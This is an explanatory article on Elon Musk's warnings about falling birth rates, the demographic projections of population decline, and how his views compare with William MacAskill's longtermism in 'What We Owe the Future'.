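# Elon Musk's warnings of population collapse and their link to longtermism

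## What Musk has said about falling birth rates since 2017

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, has warned since 2017 that falling birth rates threaten civilization. In August 2022 he recommended *What We Owe the Future* by the philosopher William MacAskill, calling it "a close match for my philosophy". The book argues for longtermism, a view about how much the distant future should matter to people alive now. Some writers connect Musk's warnings with longtermism. In *Elon Musk wants us to have more children* (2024), the historian Quinn Slobodian traces Musk's claims to "a marriage between moral philosophy and demography".

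### Four terms

Demographers mostly measure birth rates by the total fertility rate, the average number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates. Statisticians calculate it by adding up one year's birth rates for women of each age, so it can fall temporarily when many women postpone having children, even if they end up with as many as their mothers had. According to Reason's *The Depopulation Bomb*, a review of a book on population decline, the world rate has fallen from 5 in the 1960s to 2.2, and the American rate from about 3.6 in 1960 to 1.6. South Korea has the lowest rate of any country, at 0.75.

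The replacement level is the fertility rate at which each generation is as large as the last. Demographers usually put it at 2.1 children per woman rather than 2, because slightly more boys than girls are born and some girls die before they can have children. Dividing a country's fertility rate by 2.1 gives a rough estimate of how large each generation would be relative to the last without migration. At the American rate, each generation is about three quarters the size of the one before, and at the South Korean rate, just over a third. A country below replacement level can still grow for decades, as the United States has, through immigration and because large older generations are still having children or living longer.

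Pronatalism is the view that society should encourage people to have more children. In 2025, according to Reason, the White House was weighing two pronatalist measures, a $5,000 bonus per baby and a national medal for mothers of six or more. *Elon Musk and others urging people to have more kids* (Ma, 2024) names Musk and JD Vance, then the Republican candidate for vice president, as people who had brought the view to wide attention. Musk both predicts that low birth rates will do harm and calls for people to have more children, which are separate claims.

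Longtermism is the view that making the distant future go better is one of the most important moral tasks facing people today. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. MacAskill rests it on three premises. The first is that future people count, so a harm matters just as much if its victim has not been born yet. The second is that there could be a great many future people. MacAskill's book opens with pages of small human figures, each representing ten billion lives, and Slobodian reports that covering the next 500 million years this way would take 20,000 pages. The third is that people alive today can make those future lives better. None of these premises is about birth rates, so a longtermist case for worrying about low fertility needs further argument.

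### The warnings in order

Musk talked about fertility before 2017, in a passage of Ashlee Vance's 2015 biography that *the eugenecist temptation for digital elites* (Carrigan, 2015) quotes at length. "Europe, Japan, Russia, China are all headed for demographic implosion," Musk told Vance. But most of the passage is about who has children. Musk brought up the comedy film *Idiocracy*, said that wealth, education and a secular outlook are all associated with low birth rates, and thought that smart people should have children at the replacement rate or above. He added that he did not mean only smart people should have children. Carrigan concedes that the word "eugenecist" is perhaps slightly unfair. The Quint's *No, Elon Musk, Population Decline Is Not the 'Worst Risk'* also dates Musk's concern to 2015. Musk described to Vance a decline in certain countries and among certain people, not a collapse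 of the world's population.

On 6 July 2017, Musk wrote on Twitter that the world's population was "accelerating towards collapse, but few seem to notice or care". Berenson (2017), in *Elon Musk Says the World's Population Is 'Accelerating Towards Collapse'*, reports that Musk was responding to a *New Scientist* article about the year 2076, which argued that the population bomb had "imploded". Musk gave no date for the collapse and did not compare it with climate change or any other danger.

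In 2017 Musk ranked other dangers highest. Population Matters' *Elon Musk's population collapse claims reckless and flawed* (2022), a press release from a British charity that campaigns against population growth, states that as recently as 2017 Musk identified climate change as the biggest threat to humanity. The charity cites a *Rolling Stone* interview from November 2017 but omits the end of his sentence. Futurism's *Elon Musk Outlined the Two Critical Things Threatening Humanity* quotes it in full: "Climate change is the biggest threat that humanity faces this century, except for AI." The charity is right that Musk later moved population above climate, but he also continued to name AI as a threat.

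In August 2019, Musk debated Jack Ma, the chairman of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, in Shanghai. In the lightly edited exchanges in Caixin's *When Elon Met Jack* (2019), Musk called population collapse the biggest problem the world would face in 20 years, "assuming there's a benevolent AI". Ma agreed. Because of that condition, a person can accept the claim and still think AI is the greater danger. DW's *Population decline will hit China hard* (2019) quotes the remark without the condition, and so does Population Matters, which adds that Musk shared a video of the remark again in May 2022.

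On 27 July 2021 Musk went further, posting a *Wall Street Journal* article with the comment "Population collapse is potentially the greatest risk to the future of civilization". He no longer made an exception for AI, though he qualified the claim with "potentially". On 6 December he spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*'s CEO Council by video from a new Tesla factory, where he was asked about the Tesla Bot, a humanoid robot that the company had proposed as a substitute for human labor, according to The Hill's *Elon Musk*. He turned to birth rates in his answer, saying "There are not enough people." He called low and falling birth rates "one of the biggest risks to civilization", a slightly more cautious ranking than in July, but his prediction was firmer. *Elon Musk believes ‘civilization will crumble’ if people don’t have more babies* (Hou, 2021) reports that he also told the audience to look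 at the numbers, and said that without more children "civilization is going to crumble, mark my words".

Six weeks later, in January 2022, Musk called the United Nations' population projections "utter nonsense" in posts quoted in Brown's *Mars city*. He proposed multiplying last year's births by life expectancy instead, which gives the size a population would settle at if births and lifespans stayed the same for a whole lifetime. Musk called this the "best case" because births were falling. Edward Morgan, a statistician at Britain's Office for National Statistics, replied that any introductory textbook would reject the method. In the same series of posts, Musk said that if there weren't enough people for Earth, there would be none to spare for Mars. DW's *World population to decrease from 2064, researchers say* (2022) also reports this remark.

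Musk posted most often about population, and made his broadest claims, in the spring and summer of 2022. According to Population Matters, he wrote on 7 May that Japan would "eventually cease to exist" unless something changed, and on 16 June that humanity would too if trends continued. In July he wrote that "Earth is basically empty of humans" in reply to a thread on population density, which Botros (2022) describes in *Elon Musk has been talking about an ‘underpopulation crisis’ for years*.

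On 26 August 2022, Musk wrote that population collapse was "a much bigger risk to civilization than global warming". He added "(And I do think global warming is a major risk)", as quoted in TweakTown's *Elon Musk warns of bigger threat to civilization than climate change*, so he was ranking two dangers rather than dismissing climate change. The post drew replies from demographers, whom Christensen interviewed for CNN in *Elon Musk thinks the population will collapse. Demographers say it’s not happening*. When another user asked whether having more children was the only solution, Musk answered "Yes". Berger (2022), in *Elon Musk might have it backwards*, points to another remark from the same week, in which Musk defended oil and gas as a short-term need "because otherwise civilisation will crumble". He had also used "crumble" when writing about babies nine months earlier. He seems to use the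 word readily, so it perhaps shouldn't be read as a precise forecast.

In April 2025 Musk posted, "Low birth rates will end civilization," a line that Reason calls "a bit hyperbolic". In 2021 he had described low birth rates as possibly the greatest risk, but he now made an unconditional prediction, without giving a date.

Musk's 2026 statements are mostly in the present tense and about particular places. According to *Маск* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Российская газета, he responded around 1 August to a *Financial Times* article on falling birth rates by saying that deaths exceed births in 21 of the European Union's 27 countries, and that these countries have long been heading for extinction. Later that month, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, announced new support for families, including 70,000 Singapore dollars for each child between birth and age 17. Singapore's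 fertility rate had fallen to 0.87, low enough to make each generation about two fifths the size of the last without immigration. Musk commented "Humans are disappearing" on a post about the measures. According to AsiaOne's *Elon Musk weighs in again after warning Singapore was 'going extinct'* (2026), he had said in December 2024 that Singapore and many other countries were "going extinct".

Musk's public claim grew stronger over these years. In 2017 he described a trend that people were ignoring. By 2022 he ranked that trend above global warming, and in 2025 he announced the end of civilization. He may still believe all the qualifications he attached to the claim in 2019. Nearly all of these statements are a line or two long, and several are replies to other people's posts, where conditions and probabilities tend to get lost.

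### Why Musk thinks it matters

Musk seldom argues for his warnings at length. He has given at least four reasons for them on different occasions, and the same remedy would not address all of them.

One is a shortage of workers. This is the natural reading of the CEO Council exchange, which was about a machine to do people's jobs. Musk returned to the concern in Rome in December 2023, when he said that Italy might not have "enough people to work". If labor is the problem, good enough robots would do much to fix it, and so would immigration, at least for any single country. Musk's reply to the immigration argument, given in Shanghai, was "Yeah like from where?" That objection is sound for the world as a whole, which has no outside source of immigrants, but much weaker for Italy while other countries' populations are still growing.

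Far more often Musk appeals to the survival of civilization, but he conflates an aging population with one that dies out. Population Matters quotes him at a conference in May 2022 urging his listeners not to dwindle until civilization ends "with all of us in adult diapers". A society with too many pensioners is in difficulty, but it still exists, and evidence that it is coming is not evidence of extinction. Musk added a theory of history in a 2023 interview with the television host Tucker Carlson. BioEdge's *Elon Musk* reports him saying that there is "sort of a life cycle arc to civilizations", with the Egyptians, Sumerians and Romans as precedents, and that birth control and abortion have broken the old link between sexual reward and procreation. The precedents fit awkwardly, because a political order and a way of life ended with the pharaohs and the emperors, but the people of Egypt and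 Italy went on having descendants.

This is close to a third concern, the survival of particular cultures. It is the oldest of the four, if the list of imploding countries in Vance's biography counts. Musk said that losing Japan would be "a great loss for the world". The New Republic's *Elon Musk’s Weird Obsession With “Low Birth Rates” Takes an Ugly Turn* quotes him warning of "dead civilizations" in Europe while promoting a speech by a Dutch activist that the magazine describes as white nationalist. On 26 October 2026, according to Infox.ru's *Илон Маск заявил о риске исчезновения культур из-за снижения рождаемости* (2026), he remarked that many cultures are dying out. Neither robots nor a growing world population would solve this problem. Immigration would ease a labor shortage, but anyone who thinks newcomers cannot carry on a culture would see it as part of the problem. Slobodian argues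 that the talk of saving humanity ends up as "a paranoid defence of specific European cultures". The Rome remarks and the Dutch speech support that reading, but Musk's concern about Japan and Singapore does not fit it well, and he has returned to Asian countries too often for them to be an afterthought.

The last worry is that falling birth rates will leave too few people to settle Mars. SpaceX exists to settle the planet, and Brown gives its aim as a self-sustaining city of one million people by 2050. A literal shortage of settlers is hard to credit, because a million is about one in every eight thousand people now alive, and a much smaller population could still send them. Musk gave a better version of the argument in Shanghai, in a part of the debate that was not about birth rates. He wanted the actions "most likely to continue consciousness into the future", and feared that some disaster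 would leave civilization "destroyed or sufficiently impaired" before it could reach another planet. On that view, Mars needs a society on Earth rich and capable enough to keep launching rockets, and low birth rates matter if they would weaken that society before the city can survive without it.

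## What population collapse means and what the projections show

"Population collapse" can mean at least five things: slower growth of the world's population, an aging population, decline in one country, depopulation (a worldwide fall that continues generation after generation), and the end of civilization or of humanity. Good evidence for one of these can be poor evidence for another.

World population growth has already slowed. Christensen reported that in 2020 it fell below 1% for the first time since 1950. Nater (2022) wrote in *Dear Mr. Musk* that the population was still growing by 70 to 80 million people a year. Nater was replying to Musk on behalf of Population Connection, a group that would welcome a less crowded world. The population is also aging. A US Census Bureau report covered by Vesti.az in September 2026 found that people aged 65 and over now outnumber children under five,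 and projected that the older group would grow from 852 million in 2025 to 2 billion by 2060. Some countries are already shrinking. According to IISD, a quarter of humanity lives in a country whose population has peaked. AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion* reports a United Nations projection that China's population will fall from 1.4 billion in 2024 to 633 million in 2100.

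The world's population has not begun to shrink, though most demographers expect it to start this century. Musk made a different kind of claim in a 2025 Fox News interview, saying that "civilization will disappear" unless birth rates change, according to NewsNation's *Musk says ‘civilization will disappear’ unless birth rates change*. Demographers' projections of population size can't show how many people a civilization needs.

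### When the world's population will peak

The UN's latest projections, as of autumn 2026, are in *World Population Prospects 2024*. They show the world's population peaking at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and falling to 10.2 billion by 2100. The UN puts the probability of a peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier. In its central projection, world fertility falls from 2.25 children per woman in 2024 to 1.84 in 2100 (Swanson and Tayman, 2025).

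Two other research groups expect lower fertility. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria published new projections in November 2026. In the central scenario, described in *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026), the population peaks around 2080 and falls by only 2.4% before 2100, to about 10 billion. IIASA had earlier projected fertility of 1.67 children per woman in 2100. In a 2020 study, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington projected 1.66, with the population peaking in the 2060s and falling to 8.8 billion in 2100. IHME expected fertility to be below replacement in 183 of 195 countries by then (Taipei Times, 2020).

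The peak could come earlier still. UN demographers forecast 350,000 births in South Korea for 2023, but the country had 230,000. In *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, Thompson treats this error as part of a wider pattern. Swanson and Tayman argue that world fertility is probably below replacement already. *Terra Incognita*, an August 2026 paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, dates the fall below replacement to that year. It puts world fertility at about 2.2 or lower, which can be below replacement because the worldwide threshold is a little higher than the 2.1 of countries where few children die. Their model has the population peaking at 9 billion in 2056, according to *新研究* (红星新闻, 2026).

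Even in that model, the population keeps growing for 30 years after fertility falls below replacement, a delay demographers call population momentum. The number of births has probably peaked already. *After the Spike* (Spears and Geruso, 2025) gives the record as 146 million in 2012. But the population grows as long as births exceed deaths, and most of the people dying now come from the smaller generations born decades ago. About 140 million people are born each year and only 60 to 70 million die, so the population grows by 70 to 80 million. The record generations born around 2012 are about to reach childbearing age, so there will be many parents even if each has a small family. The population will start to shrink once those large generations grow old and deaths exceed births.

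### A tenth of the population in three generations

On 16 December 2023 Musk spoke in Rome at Atreju, the annual festival of Giorgia Meloni's party, Brothers of Italy. He warned that without more children "the culture of Italy, Japan and France will disappear" (Euronews, 2023). According to Slobodian, Musk also said that the world's population would be "one tenth of its current size" within three generations, and that the birth rate was "maybe half the replacement rate".

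Dividing the fertility rate by the replacement level gives the size of each generation relative to the one before. If the replacement level is 2.05 and the whole world had the American fertility rate of 2020, which was 1.66, each generation would be about 0.81 times the size of the last. After three generations 53% would remain, and after ten generations 12%. Shrinking to a tenth in three generations would require a ratio of about 0.46, or worldwide fertility near 0.95. That is less than half the present rate, and fertility would have to fall to that level immediately.

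Musk's two figures are nearly consistent, since three generations at half the replacement rate would shrink a generation to an eighth of its original size. But he had the birth rate wrong, because world fertility in 2023 was around replacement, far above half of it. His claim fits Singapore, where a fertility rate of 0.87 would leave about 8% after three generations without immigration, so he may have been applying the arithmetic of the lowest-fertility countries to the whole planet. Even in Singapore, the total population would fall more slowly than the size of each new generation, because older, larger generations would still be alive. A tenth of the world's population in 2023 is about 800 million people, and the UN projects more than ten times that many in 2100.

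Musk's claims about China were better supported. ANSA's *Immigration cannot solve the problem* (2023) reports him saying in Rome that China would lose 40% of its population. PolitiFact reports him saying that the entire United States would have to emigrate there twice every generation to make up for the loss. At China's fertility rate of about 1.2, each generation is about 41% smaller than the last. Forty percent of 1.4 billion is 560 million, somewhat less than twice the US population. Slobodian calls a similar remark from 2022 an exaggeration and puts the decline at 25%. That may be closer for the total population over the next few decades, but Musk's figure is about right for the decline from one generation to the next.

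Musk told the same audience that if the birth rate does not keep the population constant, "then people will disappear" (quoted in DP Tribune). This is true given unlimited time. Swanson and Tayman point out that even the UN's fertility rate of 1.84 would eventually reduce the population to zero if it stayed constant. But at that rate each generation is 90% as large as the last, so with 30-year generations the population would take about two centuries to halve.

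### The argument of "With a Whimper"

Michael Geruso and Dean Spears, economists at the University of Texas at Austin, make the most developed case that low fertility threatens the distant future. Musk's foundation has funded a research group that Spears directs at the university. Geruso and Spears circulated a draft in 2023 as *With a Whimper*. Oxford University Press published the chapter in 2025 as "Depopulation and Longtermism" in *Essays on Longtermism*, a collection edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad.

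Geruso and Spears start from MacAskill's figures, each of which represents ten billion lives, and note that the next 500 million years would take five million figures. They then ask how many figures would be left if people kept having families of the size now normal in much of the world. They use a cohort-component model, which follows everyone born in a given year as they age, have children and die. The model matches the UN's central projection until 2100. Each country's fertility rate then moves over a few decades to the same low level and stays there.

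At 1.66 children per woman, the model gives fewer than 30 billion future births, or three figures. About 120 billion people have been born so far, so four fifths of all human lives would already have begun. Geruso and Spears stress that 1.66 is an illustration, and they run four other rates:

| Long-run children per woman | Where that rate was normal in 2023 | Share of all births still to come | Births fall below 20 million a year | Births fall below 10 million a year |
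|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | South America | 23% | 2495 | 2660 |
| 1.66 | United States | 18% | 2345 | 2445 |
| 1.5 | Europe | 15% | 2275 | 2345 |
| 1.2 | East Asia | 14% | 2240 | 2280 |
| 1.0 | South Korea | 14% | 2235 | 2270 |

They conclude that the exact rate hardly matters. It has little effect on the total number of births, but it matters a good deal for how long people would have to respond, because births fall to ten million a year almost four centuries later at a rate of 1.8 than at 1.0.

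Geruso and Spears chose ten million births a year as an arbitrary marker for when a complex economy might be in trouble, and note that the world last had so few around 800 BCE. The comparison makes the future population seem smaller than it would be, because most ancient people died young. If people live to 80, ten million births a year sustain about 800 million people, and a shrinking population would be larger than that because it includes survivors of bigger generations. Extinction would be much further off, since at 1.66 children per woman, births would take roughly another thousand years to fall to ten thousand a year. Geruso and Spears think there is little chance of the decline following this arithmetic all the way to extinction.

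They worry that a small population would be vulnerable. One of their three economic reasons is specialization. A world with far fewer people will have far fewer molecular biologists, and may be unable to make something as intricate as an mRNA vaccine. Another is that ideas are non-rival, meaning that one person can use an idea without leaving less of it for others. Each additional person might have an idea that benefits everybody, so a shrinking population could bring technological progress to a halt.

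The last reason is fixed costs, which they illustrate with an asteroid that will kill everyone unless somebody pays to deflect it. Deflecting it costs the same however many people are alive. A tax of 0.1% on ten billion people would raise more than a tax of 50% on ten million equally rich people. The example is extreme, since ten million people is far fewer than remain in any of the five scenarios over the next few centuries. The argument about ideas applies much sooner, because it requires only that the number of researchers shrinks and that machines do not replace them.

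To judge whether fertility could recover by itself, Geruso and Spears rely mostly on completed cohort fertility, the average number of children that women born in the same year have had by the end of their childbearing years. Unlike the annual rate, it does not dip when women merely postpone births. They found 27 countries with good records where this average had fallen below 1.9 for women born since 1950, and it has not risen above 2 again in any of them. Against the suggestion that high-fertility groups such as the Amish will eventually become the majority, they point out that fertility in such groups has been falling too and that many of their children leave. In one simulation they cite, inherited high fertility took about seven centuries to have a major effect on the world's population.

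No policy has reversed the decline. In 2019 Sweden and the United States both had a fertility rate of 1.70, although Sweden spent twice the share of its national income on family benefits. Hungary spends about 5% of its national income on trying to raise births, and Slobodian reports that its fertility rate rose from 1.2 to 1.6, still well below replacement. Some gains of this kind may not last. In *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, Geruso and Spears (2026) conclude that such policies can change annual fertility rates a lot while hardly changing how many children women have over their lives, as would happen if couples had the same number of children, but earlier. They also say that coercion has done terrible harm without changing overall fertility much. They do not think anyone yet knows why fertility is falling almost everywhere, so they call for research, whereas Musk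 urges people to have more children.

### Can anyone project births to 2300?

Several critics reject the projections because they look so far ahead. The UN's stop at 2100, and Slobodian calls anything later "pure speculation" and complains that a graph Spears published in the *New York Times* had no dates on its horizontal axis. Karpf, in *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb*, calls *After the Spike* "sloppy futurism" because it dismisses the possibility that later generations will want different things. Jacobin's *Why Should We Worry About Declining Birth Rates?* (2025) is milder, calling the projected path plausible but "by no means certain".

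Geruso and Spears agree that depopulation is uncertain. Asked in the draft "How can you be so sure?", they reply that they are not, and that longtermists take asteroids and supervolcanoes seriously without being sure of those. They claim to know only that depopulation follows if fertility falls below two and stays there. *Long-term population projections* (Spears and colleagues, 2024) also models futures in which fertility recovers. This is a good answer to anyone who accuses them of prophecy. They need more support for their further claim, in a summary of *Depopulation and Longtermism*, that no future is more likely than one with too few children to replace each generation.

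Part of that support comes from the UN's forecasting record, since its 1990 projection for 2025 was only 3.6% too high. But forecasting 35 years ahead is fairly easy, because most of the people counted have already been born. That success is weak evidence that projections for 2300 will be accurate, because everyone alive then will be descended from people whose preferences nobody can survey.

They also cite a forecast by the statisticians Adrian Raftery and Hana Ševčíková, who give a 90% chance that world fertility stays below replacement out to 2300. Population Connection's *Between 2 and 26 billion?* reports that the median population in the same forecast falls from 11.1 billion in 2100 to 10.4 billion a century later, and by 2300 to 7.5 billion, slightly fewer than are alive today. Fertility can stay below replacement for a very long time without emptying the world if it falls slowly and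 not too far. IIASA's central scenario is lower, at 4.2 billion in 2300, but its other scenarios for that year range from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion. The highest is 16 times the lowest in 2300, compared with 1.6 times in 2100. Depopulation after 2100 is therefore a reasonable central expectation, but its speed is close to unknown.

### The comparison with global warming

When Musk wrote in August 2022 that population collapse was a much bigger risk than global warming, the demographers who replied mostly disputed that a collapse was happening. Joseph Chamie, a former director of the UN Population Division, told Christensen that some countries were shrinking but the world was not, and that Musk was "better off making cars". Kenneth Johnson of the University of New Hampshire would not call even the American fall in births a collapse, and attributed part of it to fewer teenage mothers.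 William Frey of the Brookings Institution said the United States could admit more immigrants at any time. They were right about the present, but Musk was warning about the future, so their replies only partly answer him, and evidence since then has given his warning somewhat more support. In 2022 the UN estimated a 50% chance that the world's population would level off or start falling by 2100.

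Experts also told Christensen that population collapse and climate change are hard to compare, and Musk did not say what he meant by "bigger". If he meant more likely or sooner, he was wrong. The world has already warmed by about 1.5 degrees Celsius, whereas the UN's central projection has the population falling by about 1% between its peak and 2100. He could still have meant that depopulation would eventually do more damage, which is possible over several centuries if fertility never recovers and a smaller population loses the ability to innovate and protect itself. Nobody has shown that either condition will hold, and people would have generations to respond. The two dangers may also be connected. Fortune (2022) objected that Musk had them backwards, because worry about climate change is putting young people off having children.

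*The Environmental Benefits of Low Fertility and Population Decline are Overstated* (Kuruc, 2026) shows that population changes too slowly for low birth rates to work as a climate policy, although some people welcome them for that reason. About three quarters of the people who will live in the United States in 2050 have already been born, so 10% fewer births from now on would make that year's population only 2.5% smaller. The reduction would mostly be in children, who earn and consume less than adults.

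Kuruc and colleagues, including Spears, also simulated an impossibly fast recovery, in which every country below replacement returns to it immediately and permanently. Compared with the UN's baseline, the world would have 17% more people in 2100 and be less than 0.1 degrees warmer in 2200. This assumes fairly pessimistic emissions, which warm the planet by almost 3.5 degrees by 2100. If heavy emissions continued through the 22nd century, the extra people could add as much as a third of a degree, but warming would reach six degrees even with the smaller population. Kuruc adds that a larger economy could more easily afford to remove carbon dioxide from the air, since the cost of removing a given amount does not depend on how many people share it.

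## How closely Musk's views match What We Owe the Future

On 2 August 2022, a little over three weeks before he ranked population collapse above global warming, Musk shared William MacAskill's post announcing that *What We Owe the Future* was available to pre-order, and added: "Worth reading. This is a close match for my philosophy." The book came out on 16 August, according to Conversations with Tyler's *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation (Ep. 156)* (2022).

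Musk may have had an advance copy, and "Worth reading" suggests that he had read at least part of the book. But he did not say so, and he could have written the same words after reading only MacAskill's announcement. That post defined longtermism in one sentence and introduced a thread with more detail, so "This" could refer to the book, the thread or the definition. Anyone who cares about the distant future could call the definition a close match without having an opinion on MacAskill's chapters about population.

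Benzinga's *Elon Musk Says This Upcoming Book Is 'Close Match' For His Philosophy* noted that Musk had been discussing population collapse in the preceding days, but Musk did not connect the book to that topic. The Conversation later described the match as being with "MacAskill's effective altruism", although the post Musk shared was about longtermism. The difference matters because many effective altruists work on present-day poverty and disease, where Musk's record is furthest from theirs. The book cannot have prompted his concern about birth rates, which was on record at least seven years before it came out.

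### Falling fertility in MacAskill's book

MacAskill's main worry about low fertility is stagnation, a long halt in technological and economic progress. He argues that each advance takes more work than the last, so progress continues only while research effort keeps growing. What We Owe The Future's *End Notes* give his calculation. From 1950 to 2014, American output per person grew by a factor of 3.7, a little under two doublings. Research effort grew by a factor of about 12 over roughly the same period, or three and a half doublings. MacAskill concludes that doubling the level of technology takes about four times as much research effort. Another measure of technological progress implies eight times as much, but he uses the lower figure to be cautious.

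Countries can increase research effort by putting a larger share of people into research, but once that share reaches its ceiling, they need more people. MacAskill relies on the IHME's population projection because he thinks the UN underestimated how far fertility would fall. Musk also distrusted the UN's forecasts, but he replaced them with a single multiplication rather than a published model.

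MacAskill fears that progress might halt when people can engineer deadly pathogens but cannot yet defend against them. A small yearly risk of catastrophe would then add up over the centuries.

MacAskill considers two ways that technology might make up for having fewer people. AI could take over much of the research. Biotechnology might also help, through cloning scientists with "Einstein-level research abilities" and training them from an early age, or through genetically engineering people to be better researchers. Some readers have seen only a shortened quotation that makes the second idea sound like a proposal. In the full passage, MacAskill questions whether it is feasible and expects laws and social norms to impede it. He adds that the decision not to clone people "may well be for the best", since cloning could help bad values become permanent. But he takes the possibility seriously,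 and he thinks stagnation is likely without a breakthrough technology or a new population boom.

MacAskill also thinks more people would be good in itself, whatever they contribute to research. *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, a hostile review, quotes his argument that good lives are good, that more of a good thing is better, and that "increasing the number of good lives makes the world better". Philosophers call this the total view. Its main rival is the intuition of neutrality, the idea that adding a good life does not in itself make the world better or worse. MacAskill found the total view unintuitive at first but later changed his mind.

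MacAskill also gives practical reasons to have children. In a passage quoted in *Good Breeding, Population Ethics and all that* (Schliesser, 2023), he says that children grow up to pay taxes, build infrastructure and develop new ideas, and that a good enough life is also good for the child. He says that governments should not ban abortion or limit access to contraception. Schliesser replies that a government could follow both rules and still favor some kinds of parents over others.

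Slobodian writes that MacAskill ends the book with three ways of making a difference: donation, political activism and having children. This overstates the place of children in MacAskill's advice. The summary in Time, which cites page numbers, includes a fourth way, spreading good ideas, and quotes MacAskill's view that choice of career is "by far the most important decision" for a person's lifetime impact. His advice on having children is partly a reply to people who think it is wrong because of the carbon emissions. He tells them that their children will also do a lot of good.

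### Survival, space and AI

Musk and MacAskill agree most closely about the survival of humanity. According to Time, MacAskill puts the chance that extinction or collapse will end civilization this century at 1% or more, which he considers high. Both describe the stakes in terms of consciousness. MacAskill writes of a "brief and slender flame of consciousness" that could go out forever, and Musk told the podcaster Joe Rogan in February 2025 that people could now "extend consciousness beyond our home planet". Matthew Purdy quotes this remark in *The Techno-Futuristic Philosophy Behind Elon Musk's Mania*, a New York Times article of 29 May 2025 that Deccan Herald reprinted. Their timescales are similar too. MacAskill assumes that Earth will remain habitable for perhaps 500 million years, and Musk told Fox News that people have "several hundred million years" before they must leave.

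Musk and MacAskill both favor settling space, but for somewhat different reasons. Musk calls a Mars colony "life insurance of life collectively". In a 2017 email to a Tesla lawyer, he said he wanted a larger pay package so he could put the money toward Mars and reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. He told Rogan that Mars had to become self-sufficient before a nuclear war or a meteor, or before civilization died "with a whimper in adult diapers". Low birth rates are therefore one reason he wants to settle Mars soon. Time magazine connects MacAskill's case for space settlement with the total view, on which a larger human population would be a gain even if Earth were perfectly safe.

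Musk's numbers on AI are at least as alarming as MacAskill's. MacAskill wrote that nobody could reasonably put the chance of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, below 10% over the next fifty years. Asked in 2025 about killer robots annihilating humanity, Musk answered "Twenty percent likely", according to Purdy. Both also worry about the values of powerful AI systems. MacAskill thinks AI could allow an ideology to last for millions of years, and wants people to avoid making any one set of values permanent while it may still be wrong. Musk's concern is more partisan. In February 2025 he said the greatest existential danger was someone programming "the woke mind virus" into AI.

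### Birth rates and climate change

MacAskill and Musk both want people to have more children, and both think low fertility could damage the long-term future. But MacAskill treats stagnation as one danger among several, alongside AI, engineered pathogens and war between great powers. He says reducing the risk of another world war is one of the most important ways to safeguard civilization this century. Nothing in his argument supports Musk's claim that a collapsing birth rate is "the biggest danger civilization faces by far", made in a post quoted in NDTV's *Elon Musk's Foundation Made One Of Its Biggest Ever Donations. See Details* (2023).

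MacAskill's worry also depends on people doing the research. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity he co-founded, he said he had "really changed" his view of how soon human-level AI might arrive and now took the possibility quite seriously. If AI systems can do the work of human researchers, a shortage of people need not slow progress, and this part of the case for higher birth rates becomes much weaker.

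Musk also expects a great deal from machines. He sees an 80% chance that robots will bring "extreme prosperity for all", according to Purdy. Yet in August 2026 he was still warning that "Humans are disappearing", AsiaOne reported. He may doubt that the robots will arrive in time, but more likely productivity was never his main concern.

Musk and MacAskill are closer on global warming than their reputations suggest. Schliesser (2022), in *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1*, quotes MacAskill on seven to ten degrees of warming. MacAskill says this would do enormous harm in the tropics, and calls it a colossal injustice because the countries there have contributed least to climate change. But he finds it "hard to see how even this could lead directly to civilisational collapse". One reason, given in his notes, is that even 15 degrees of warming would not push North America, Europe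 or China past the temperatures that kill the major food crops.

Musk could cite that passage to support one part of his comparison, that global warming is unlikely to end civilization, but not the other part, that population collapse is a much bigger risk. Both men think climate change matters. Musk calls it a major risk and runs an electric car company, while MacAskill recommends donating to clean-energy innovation. MacAskill also has a longtermist reason to leave coal in the ground, because survivors of a future collapse might need it to industrialize again.

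### Does Musk want more people, or only enough?

On the total view, a larger number of good lives is better even when humanity is in no danger. Someone who cares only about survival has no reason to want more people than survival requires. Both views are reasons to raise fertility while it is below replacement, so Musk's support for larger families does not show which he holds.

Musk's arguments nearly always appeal to survival. "If you don't make new humans, there's no humanity," he told the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis in 2024, according to Purdy. In Rome in 2023 he warned of what would happen if there were too few births to keep the population constant, but did not say that it should grow. His remark that Earth is "basically empty of humans" implies that there is room for more people, but not that the world would be better with them.

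The best evidence that Musk accepts the total view is a 2022 post in which he shared a link to "Astronomical Waste", a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, with the comment "Likely the most important paper ever written." Bostrom estimated how many people could live if humanity settled the galaxies around our own, and calculated that each second of delay loses the potential for more than ten trillion human beings. This is a loss on the total view, which counts people who will never exist, but on the intuition of neutrality their absence is not bad in itself.

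But Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should care more about whether humanity ever settles space than about how soon. The resources of space will last for billions of years, so even a long delay would waste only a small fraction of them, whereas extinction would waste them all. Someone concerned only with survival could admire Bostrom's conclusion without accepting the calculation behind it, and Musk did not say which part impressed him. He may hold the total view, but he has not used it to defend his warnings about birth rates.

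MacAskill has since put more emphasis on what happens if humanity survives. In *Better Futures* (2025), he argues that avoiding extinction is not enough, because the future could still fall far short of what is possible. Musk rarely addresses this in his arguments about population, which usually focus on whether humanity will survive at all.

### Money and messages

Musk was in contact with longtermists well before he recommended the book. In 2015 he gave about $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce the dangers of powerful technologies. According to Purdy, the institute put some of the money toward Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which has since closed. The donation is good evidence of Musk's early interest in AI safety, but it had nothing to do with birth rates.

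In March 2022, five months before the endorsement, MacAskill wrote to Musk about Twitter. He was acting as a go-between for Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and major donor to effective altruist causes, who had for some time been "potentially interested in purchasing it and then making it better for the world". The messages show that MacAskill and Musk were in touch before Musk praised the book, but not what Musk thought of MacAskill's philosophy.

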